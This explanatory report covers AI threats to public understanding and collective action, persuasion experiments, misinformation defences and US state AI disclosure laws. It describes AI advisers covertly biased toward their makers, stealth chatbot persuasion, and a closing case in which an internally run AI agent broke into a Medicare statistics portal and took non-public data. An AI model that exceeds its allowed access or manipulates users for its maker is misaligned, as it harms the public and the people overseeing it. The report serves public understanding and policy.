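# Defending public understanding and collective action against AI interference: the proposed measures and the evidence for them

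## What epistemic interference is and how AI could cause it

Epistemic interference is the erosion, deliberate or not, of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief. Propaganda states and corporate campaigns to sow doubt about climate science have both done this kind of damage. The concern is that artificial intelligence could make deliberate interference cheaper and accidental interference more likely.

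The term "epistemic interference" comes from Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought. She used it in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours as part of its series on the problems it considers most pressing. The profile is about a small group gaining large and unchecked power over everyone else with the help of AI. Hadshar thinks this could happen through some mix of three things. A group could use AI to seize control of a government or another institution. It could grow so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. Or most people could lose the ability to see what is going on and respond.

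Most people stand to lose from a seizure of power or an extreme concentration of wealth, so they have good reason to resist it together. Whoever is gathering the power has as much reason to keep them from noticing, or from organising once they do. Hadshar gives the example of military coups, which some scholars treat as coordination games. An officer who would resist if others did may stay in barracks if he can't tell what they will do, which helps to explain how 60 soldiers could depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. In a later note, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, she adds that control of information has also played a significant part in democratic backsliding. Power also makes interference easier, since a group that has captured a government or a leading company can control more of what people hear. Hadshar doubts that interference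 alone would produce extreme power concentration, but she thinks it makes the other dangers harder to stop.

### Four routes, some of them accidental

Hadshar lists four ways AI could cause interference, but she calls the list tentative. It may leave out important ways and include some that turn out not to matter.

The first obstacle is secrecy, because people can't oppose actions they don't know about. People in AI companies and governments have reasons to hide what they are doing, especially if they are seeking power for themselves. Even those who want to be open may find it technically hard to tell the public what AI systems can do, and how their owners use them, without leaking sensitive details.

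The speed of AI progress could have a similar effect even if nobody hides anything. If the world changes faster than people can follow, those with the best AI systems and the most computing power may be the only ones who can understand what is happening in time to act on it.

AI advisers are chatbots and agents that people rely on to explain events or recommend decisions. Their answers might favour the company that built them, either because the company trained them that way or because nobody thought about how the training would skew them. In a fictional example from Hadshar, set in the 2030s, the US president wants to block a merger that would put 60% of the country's AI computing power under one company. Citizens ask their AI advisers what to think. Most of those advisers are older models from the two merging firms, and they produce persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national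 interest.

The last entry is persuasion and manipulation campaigns. Someone with superior AI could try to influence each member of Congress individually, with tailored arguments, offers of money and AI help with re-election. Hadshar says nobody yet knows how powerful such techniques will be, and that people's defences may already be quite good.

Persuasion campaigns are deliberate, speed is a side effect, and secrecy and biased advice can be either. Zershaaneh Qureshi's December 2025 interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours covers a case in between. If only the powerful have the best models and data, they will understand events far better than everybody else, even if nobody has lied. The distinction affects which measures can work. A rule against lying won't help when the world is moving too fast, and better tools for the public won't expose a company's secret plans.

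Qureshi also asked Hadshar whether any of this is likely. Qureshi pointed out that people have long worried about misinformation, yet research by Hugo Mercier and others found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to fool than people have warned. The public also doesn't much trust AI, Qureshi argued, and would surely discount what a chatbot told them about its own maker. Hadshar replied that she doesn't expect today's news habits to last. She thinks that once events and content come fast enough, people will need AI to filter them whether they trust it or not. An outrageously biased system might drive everyone away, but a mildly biased one probably wouldn't. She also thinks the general public may be the wrong group to watch, and asks how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. Current behaviour doesn't settle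 whether her forecast is right. She concedes that things could turn out fine, or even improve, because AI also makes facts easier to check.

### Two other accounts

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, divide the subject differently, into three mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harm such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The second is cognitive offloading, which means handing one's thinking to a machine. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems from other AI systems' output, so the range of ideas in circulation narrows. They say this already makes ideas more alike and may later split people into separate groups. Several of the paper's thirty authors helped run the persuasion experiments described below.

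Yang and colleagues do not include secrecy among their mechanisms, and Hadshar lists neither offloading nor feedback loops. The lists probably differ because Hadshar starts from who might gain power, while Yang and colleagues start from how people come to believe things. Offloading adds a distinct risk to Hadshar's list, because it could weaken people's judgement even if every AI adviser were honest. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it as the habit of endorsing a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or holding on to a belief because the system keeps affirming it. The paper separates this from milder cases in which the system offers reasons and the user engages with them.

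Until recently the evidence that offloading does harm came mostly from surveys and interviews, which can't show whether AI use weakens thinking or whether people who think less use more AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments that assigned people at random to work with or without AI help, so that later differences between the groups could be attributed to the help and not to the kind of people in each. Those who had AI help gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work without it. Giving up sooner on a task is well short of losing political judgement, but the measured effect is in the direction that Yang and colleagues fear.

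Forethought published its own account in 2026, *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*. It isn't independent of the 80,000 Hours profile, since Hadshar works at Forethought and the article was posted from her forum account, rosehadshar. The good is everything AI could do to help people reason, such as tracing where a claim came from or making high-quality forecasts available to anyone. The bad is harm that nobody intends. Plausible but wrong text accumulates in fields where it is hard to check, people come to depend on poor tools, and private streams of content absorb each person's attention. The ugly is deliberate harm through automated propaganda, attacks on the institutions people use to find out what is true, and surveillance that punishes people for what they seem to be thinking. Forethought treats the bad and the ugly as two ends of a spectrum. For example, a company that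 trains a model to raise profits may bias it without admitting to itself that it has done so.

The article's most consequential claim is that both improvement and decline reinforce themselves. People with good information and good tools can recognise which new tools would help them, so they get better ones, while people with bad information can't tell, so the gap widens. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of self-reinforcing improvement, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives as an example of decline. AI adds more feedback loops, because developers train new models partly on what older models wrote, so errors can carry over, and because the first AI systems people use shape what they expect and will pay for later.

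Several things limit these spirals, and the argument depends on AI weakening those limits. Distorting what a whole society believes has always taken many willing helpers, and the worse the distortion, the fewer people want to help, but AI could do the helpers' work. People also adapt to new kinds of deception, but only at human speed, which AI could outpace. Forethought accepts that the decline can only go so far, because people aren't infinitely suggestible and can often check claims against reality or against what other countries report, though it thinks AI may let the decline go further. All this is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the feedback loops are compared with the limits on them, and one can find historical examples of either spiral after the fact. The argument gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that a spiral has begun.

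### From a fact to joint action

A public response to a fact depends on a chain of steps. With the merger in Hadshar's story, for example, somebody first has to reveal what the companies are planning. Reports and comments from people and machines then appear, and others correct the false ones. AI advisers explain what it all means, individuals make up their minds, and groups debate it. Finally, people act together by voting, protesting, striking or pressing their representatives. The table shows which of the threats above affect each step.

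| Step | What can go wrong | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders disclose facts | Companies and governments hide what they are building or doing | Secrecy |
| Content and speakers appear | Fabricated evidence and fake people crowd out real ones | Persuasion campaigns |
| Others correct false claims | Claims spread faster than anyone can check them | Speed |
| AI advisers interpret events | Answers lean towards the maker's interests | Biased AI advisers |
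| Individuals judge | People yield to skilled persuasion or stop thinking the matter through | Persuasion campaigns, cognitive offloading |
| Groups deliberate | People no longer share the same information, or events overtake the discussion | Fragmentation, speed |
| People act together | Fear of punishment keeps people quiet, or they act too late | Surveillance, speed |

A failure early in the chain affects every later step. Careful voters and honest AI advisers are of little use if the merger plan never leaks. A failure at the last step can waste the earlier ones, since people may fully understand their situation and still not act because each expects to act alone. Hadshar's four routes cover this last step the least. Apart from speed, the threat to it is one on Forethought's list.

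*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) instead divides the process into three stages (input, processing and feedback) and focuses more on what institutions do with public opinion once it has formed.

### How strong AI persuasion is

Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other route. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults held text conversations with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group took the same survey without a persuasive conversation, to show how much opinions would have shifted anyway. The difference between the groups is the persuasion effect, which averaged 9.4 points. Combining the most persuasive model,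 instructions and training would raise it to an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

A month after one set of conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The experiments mainly tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, and they gave little support to some common fears. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most, and had it choose from at least twelve candidates at every turn. This raised a small, freely available model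 from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to the owners of the biggest models, which eases the concern about concentrated power but adds to the concern that propaganda could be produced at low cost. The small effect of personalisation is also relevant to Hadshar's picture of tailored lobbying, although a lobbyist could learn far more about a senator than a survey respondent's age and party.

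Information did make models more persuasive. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across eight strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. However, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o argued with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive. They seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

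Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

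Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it was limited to human length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which again suggests that its advantage came from volume.

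People were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on those who build and deploy it than on its audience. They add that power could concentrate in AI companies even if everyone can use the same systems, because a company can decide which positions its models will argue for.

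AI persuasion affected behaviour as well as opinion. People who had talked with an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people in the control group. People who had talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave about 7 pence more. These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people had a new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

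All of these people had agreed to discuss the topic, whereas an AI adviser that slips its views into ordinary use has to wait for the topic to come up or raise it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and people noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a much subtler approach. They built a chatbot service and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for a month so that they got used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary chatbot, and one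 of these two also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about a third of a typical person's distance from the average answer. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from no shift.

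Part of the explanation is that users seldom saw the message. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw the message. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their views shifted no more. A passing mention is probably just a weak argument. Users in the covert group also caught on a little. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

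This is good evidence against the idea that a biased AI adviser could quietly reverse public opinion on an issue people rarely raise. It is weaker evidence about the merger in Hadshar's story, where citizens ask their advisers about the issue the companies care about. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that case. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot and had it favour social media for some of them. Opinion shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The main experiment also covered only one policy, and the researchers kept the chatbot's instructions deliberately restrained and did not change its training. A determined company could do more, at a greater risk of getting caught.

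The experiments measure how far opinions on a policy move, but not whether people can still understand what is going on around them or organise, which is how epistemic interference is defined. In *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post introducing her profile, Hadshar says that interference might have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too. But when writing the profile, she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how interference would happen in practice, how much it matters or how anyone could stop it. She hoped she had missed the good work, but thought it more likely that there wasn't much to find.

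## How to tell whether a defence works

There may be little research on epistemic interference, but researchers have spent years testing measures against misinformation, many of which could also defend against interference. Most of the successful tests show only that people in a survey got better at doubting false headlines, at least for a while, not that a country became harder to deceive.

### Four levels of outcome

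Suppose the two companies in Hadshar's merger story spread a false claim that foreign regulators have already approved the deal, and a fact-checker corrects it. The correction could succeed at four levels.

| Level | What success would look like | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Readers stop believing the claim | Ask them in a survey |
| Behaviour | Readers stop passing it on, or write to their representatives | Record what people share, sign, give or vote for |
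| Institutional decisions | The regulator judges the merger on accurate information | Compare decisions in similar cases |
| Capacity to resist | People would notice and oppose the next abuse, even one nobody predicted | No agreed measure |

A defence that works at one level may not work at the next. Fact-checks can correct a false belief without reducing support for a deceitful politician, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), a guide for policymakers. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK Government Office for Science, describes an analysis of 42 studies of inoculation, which shows people a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they can resist the full version. Inoculation helped people judge what to believe but didn't significantly change their willingness to share misinformation.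 *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) adds that different kinds of misinformation may do different damage. Talk that shows no regard for the truth might polarise people even if it convinces few of them, and a survey of beliefs wouldn't detect this.

A defence can also matter a great deal without changing what the average person believes. A law protecting whistleblowers might not change any survey result, but it could allow a whistleblower to give one journalist or judge the document that exposes a merger plan. The Carnegie Endowment warns that averages can hide the groups that matter most, such as people with unusual influence or a propensity for violence.

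Beliefs get most of the attention because they are the easiest to study. A researcher can recruit thousands of people online, show half of them a correction and question everyone a few minutes later. Behaviour is harder to study because social media companies hold much of the data, and the experts whom Baird and colleagues consulted said that major platforms had tightened researchers' access since 2022–23. Trials can be very large when researchers do have access. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports trials of simple reminder messages on about 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. Institutional decisions are harder still to study, since there may be only one regulator ruling on one merger. A society's capacity to resist may not be visible until somebody tries to abuse power.

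Under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, platforms report what they are doing about the problem. But Baird and colleagues note that nobody developed the indicators that were supposed to show whether the code was reducing disinformation.

### Judging better or just doubting more

Even a study of beliefs can mislead if it measures belief only in false claims. Suppose people rate their belief in various claims from 0 to 100, giving true claims an average of 60 and false ones 40. After some training, the averages fall to 50 and 30. A study that used only false claims would report a ten-point improvement, even though people had only become more sceptical of all claims. If the average for true claims had stayed at 60 while the average for false ones fell to 30, people would have become better at telling them apart.

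Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring discernment instead:

discernment = average rating of true claims − average rating of false claims

In this example, discernment starts at 20, stays there when both averages fall by ten points, and rises to 30 when only belief in the false claims falls by ten. Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies and found cases in which belief in false content fell significantly but discernment didn't improve.

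General scepticism makes people less accurate overall because true news is far more common than false news. In a hypothetical feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, a ten-point fall in belief in every item makes people more accurate about 5 items and less accurate about 95. People may already be too sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people could tell true news from false, but were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

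Guay and colleagues also want researchers to report the two averages separately, because the same gain in discernment can come from believing more of everything or less of everything. The formula gives equal weight to accepting a truth and rejecting a falsehood. They argue that researchers who think one matters more should choose different weights and state them before running the experiment.

Altay and Pfänder pointed out in a conference abstract that the measure mixes up how well people can tell true from false with how readily they believe things in general. Suppose a reader accepts any headline that seems true enough to pass some threshold. True headlines seem truer to her than false ones by one standard deviation on average, so the two kinds overlap. With a low threshold, she might accept 93% of the true headlines and 69% of the false ones, a gap of 24 points. If she raises her threshold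 by one standard deviation, she accepts 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. Her measured discernment has improved by 14 points, but she is no better at telling the two kinds apart. If she raises the threshold by the same amount again, the gap falls back to 24 points.

Signal detection theory is a statistical method that separately estimates people's ability to tell true from false and their threshold for believing a claim. It hasn't settled the argument about prebunking, which means preparing people for misinformation before they see it, such as by inoculation. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* applied the method to 30 experiments with 30,530 people. It found that prebunking raised their thresholds but didn't improve their ability, whereas financial incentives improved ability without changing the threshold. *A Signal Detection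 Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2026) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found the opposite, that inoculation games and videos improved ability without making people more sceptical. Its authors include Sander van der Linden, who has called prebunking a "first line of defence". The first analysis also covered media literacy training and other methods, which may explain part of the difference, but it reached the same negative conclusion about inoculation specifically.

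Measuring discernment also doesn't help when every claim is true. The Carnegie Endowment points out that people can assemble true facts into a misleading story. An AI adviser could do this by listing only the benefits of the merger, and its users could still score perfectly on a test of true and false headlines. To detect the harm, a study would have to compare their conclusions with those of people who had also heard the drawbacks.

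### From one person to a whole population

A defence that works well on one person may do little for a population. A rough estimate of the share of harm it removes is:

share of people reached × share who notice × reduction per person × share of the effect that lasts

In an invented example, 40% of the people who encounter a false claim use a service that carries a warning against it, and 75% of those notice the warning. It halves their belief in the claim, and 60% of that effect remains a month later. The warning therefore removes 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09, or 9%, of the harm. A trial in which everyone saw the warning and was questioned straight away would have shown a 50% reduction.

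Under this formula, doubling the share of people who notice the warning would raise the harm removed to 18%. But even a perfect warning whose effect never faded would remove only 30% of the harm, because no more than 30% of people notice it. The real figure could be lower than the formula gives if the people who notice warnings are the ones who need them least.

Now suppose the people spreading the claim adapt. They move half of the affected audience into private groups that don't carry the warning, cutting the warning's reach to 20%. They also reword the claim so that the warning fits it less well and reduces belief by only 30%. The warning now removes 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.027, or 2.7%, of the harm. If they also make the campaign 10% bigger, total harm ends up about 7% higher than before the warning was introduced, compared with 10% higher without the warning. Few experiments include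 an opponent who can respond like this. Baird and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, people who spread misinformation often switch topics, for example from COVID-19 to climate change.

Attackers face the same arithmetic, as the low reach of the covert messages in the experiment by Velez and colleagues showed.

There is little data on how long a defence's effects last, and it is not very encouraging. Baird and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of prebunking can last up to three months if people get brief reminders. They also cite a study of media literacy teaching that found no measurable effect after six months. A defence may also correct one belief without teaching any general skill, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports for conversations with AI.

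### What the broad reviews found

Some reviews compare many measures at once. *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023) covered labels and corrections, the two remedies that researchers had examined most. It included 18 papers, containing 43 studies, from a database of 4,798 publications.

In January 2024 the Carnegie Endowment rated ten kinds of measure by how much researchers knew about them, how well they seemed to work and how easily they could reach many people. None did well on all three. Fact-checking had the most research behind it, but its results varied with wording, source and audience for reasons nobody understood well. Carnegie therefore advised governments to spread their efforts over several measures and adjust them as evidence came in. It had chosen the ten partly because researchers could plausibly study them. It left out stronger gatekeeping by political parties, new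 incentives for platforms and efforts to address the causes of public distrust, though it thought these might do even more good.

Another 2024 review, by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues, covered only measures aimed at individuals. It gathered 81 papers on nine types of measure, including accuracy reminders, warning labels and media literacy tips. The review did not rank the measures because the experiments differed too much in what they asked people to do and what they measured, according to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*. Some experiments tested whether people believed a claim after a correction, while others tested how well people could sort headlines or check a website. Few had looked at long-term effects.

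A megastudy tests many measures in one experiment, so their results can be compared. *Combating misinformation* tested nine on 33,233 people in the United States, using the same true, false and misleading headlines throughout. A wide variety of the measures improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. This is good evidence that the benefits don't depend on a single technique. But the participants judged headlines that researchers had picked, and nobody was trying to defeat the measures.

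Average effects across many studies tend to be modest. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined 56 samples totalling 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Interventions that followed several recommended practices, such as addressing the specific belief a person held, could exceed 0.3.

The May 2026 review by Baird and colleagues is a better guide to current knowledge. They found 228 reviews of research on false and misleading information. Of these, 116 dealt with countermeasures, and 69 of those 116 had appeared in 2024 or 2025. They agree with the Carnegie Endowment that no single measure is enough. They also conclude that voluntary promises by platforms have not produced consistent results, and that measures aimed only at individual users are unlikely to achieve much at scale.

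Baird and colleagues' list of research needs resembles the gaps that Kozyreva and colleagues found two years earlier, despite the new work since. They call for tests on live platforms, longer follow-ups, measurements of actual behaviour, and new research on whether existing measures still work where people get their information through AI. Another recent survey, WIK's *Disinformation in the context of online platforms*, also finds that prebunking and accuracy reminders work in controlled settings but run into problems in real use. Baird and colleagues nevertheless think the harms are well enough established for governments to act now. The Carnegie Endowment was more cautious, stressing how little anyone knew about the influence of disinformation.

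For AI in particular, the main review is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Hadshar contributed to it. The report found many laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory or works better there than human-made content. It found mixed evidence for every proposed remedy. Training models to be truthful, for instance, requires somebody to define truth, and it can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect. The report also found little research on whether measures to make society more resilient work against AI, and it took its examples of such measures from risks that didn't involve AI. It came out in February 2026, before Hackenburg and colleagues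 showed that AI could out-persuade elite debaters. Their experiment strengthened the evidence on the threat but didn't test a defence.

### Testing effects on a whole society

Comparing individuals with a control group works poorly when people influence one another. If people who see a correction pass it on to friends in the control group, both groups improve and the correction looks useless. Trials of individuals can also miss effects that depend on joint action. In a hypothetical workplace of 100 people, each person will strike only if at least 50 others will. Privately persuading ten of them that a strike is justified produces no strikers, so a trial would show no effect. Making the same case to all 100 at a meeting might lead everyone to strike.

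A researcher testing a whole country's defences would also have to wait for a crisis, and would have no identical country without those defences for comparison. Researchers cannot deliberately expose half the voters to disinformation during a real election, either. Baird and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect kinds of evidence.

Researchers can assign whole towns or schools at random, so that people who talk to each other mostly get the same treatment. But people in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each extra resident adds less information than someone from elsewhere would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people studied in each town and r is the share of the variation in their answers that lies between towns. With 500 participants in each of 20 towns and an r of 0.05, the 10,000 people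 provide about as much information as 385 independent participants. Online content also crosses town boundaries, so the treatment may still reach the comparison towns.

Natural experiments use differences that arose by accident, such as a broadcaster's signal reaching one valley but not the next. Baird and colleagues cite studies of this general kind which found that partisan media and misinformation can increase hate crimes and change how people behave in a pandemic. The method can capture behaviour across whole communities, provided they didn't already differ in some other way that matters. However, these studies measure harms, and don't show that a particular defence would undo them. For example, the Carnegie Endowment sees strong evidence that the decline of local newspapers has eroded civic engagement and trust, but nobody has directly tested whether paying for local journalism would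 restore them.

Historical cases can include every step from a hidden fact to an institution's decision. The coup in Dahomey makes it plausible that uncertainty about other people can stop a majority from resisting. But such cases are few, none of the older ones involved AI, the people who study them already know how they ended, and successful secrecy leaves few records.

In an exercise, officials and journalists might respond to a staged crisis, such as a fabricated recording released the night before a vote. This can reveal practical failures, for instance that nobody has the authority to confirm that the recording is fake. But the participants know something is about to happen, and they lose little if they respond badly.

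Computer simulations can provide the missing comparison, because a researcher can run the same simulated society repeatedly with and without a defence. But the results depend on assumptions about how people behave. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the cost of getting content in front of people will limit the impact of AI persuasion. That cost would be much lower for a company whose chatbot people already use every day.

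## Requiring AI developers and governments to disclose what they are doing

A disclosure rule requires insiders to tell outsiders what they are doing, so that people can oppose a plan like the merger in Hadshar's story without waiting for a leak. It can also help when events move too fast to follow, because a regulator who learns in March what an unreleased model can do has longer to prepare than one who finds out when it launches in June.

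### How a disclosure rule works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. State officials also receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and reports of "critical safety incidents".

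The definitions are narrow. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. Developers must report any harm from such a catastrophe. They must also report any death or injury that results from losing control of a model, or from somebody stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Finally, they must report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

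Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The public sees much less. Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must normally describe what they removed and why. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' complaints are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor a yearly summary, with the incidents anonymised and combined. An incident in February 2027 might not appear until January 2028, without the company's name. The office may choose to pass on individual reports sooner.

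The people who receive a report also have to understand it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress whom the White House had briefed on a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. Emergency officials reading about an unreleased model could have the same problem, because SB 53 requires them to review incident reports but does not give them access to the model.

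### Three state laws compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York details below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois reporting deadlines come from the state senate's Republican caucus (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

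| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Mostly starts 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
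| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in Wiley's summary | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer determines that one has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. Large privately owned developers must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, which could help officials watching for concentrated power. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report dangers to public health or safety.

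Neither of the other two states has an equivalent to the Illinois audits. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, describes them as compliance audits, so a company with a weak framework might pass by following it. The law also sets requirements for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists both the framework requirement and the audits among the provisions that take effect later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that employees will get confidential channels for raising safety concerns.

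The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the penalty does. Not every company objects to such rules. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026), although one expert suggested that safety was only part of its motive. Congress could still override all three laws.

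### What the laws leave out

SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others. A company could use an unreleased model for its own research or lobbying for months without publishing anything about it. California and New York do require summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but these are confidential. They are normally due every three months, which is a long time when events are moving fast, and California lets a developer choose another schedule if it is reasonable.

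Disclosure rules cover governments less fully than they cover developers. Both states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A 2020 presidential order required federal civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but it exempted defence and national security systems.

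Most epistemic interference also falls outside the definitions, because it doesn't kill anyone or damage property. Examples include training an AI adviser to favour a merger and using a secret model to plan a campaign against the merger's opponents.

A rule meant to limit concentrated power would have to cover other things, such as who inside a company can use its best models and what goals the company has trained them to pursue. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that developers share information about what their models can do, the specifications for how the models should behave, and how the developers are using their computing power, but no state requires all of this.

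### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

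Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and used an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there picked up the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

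OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

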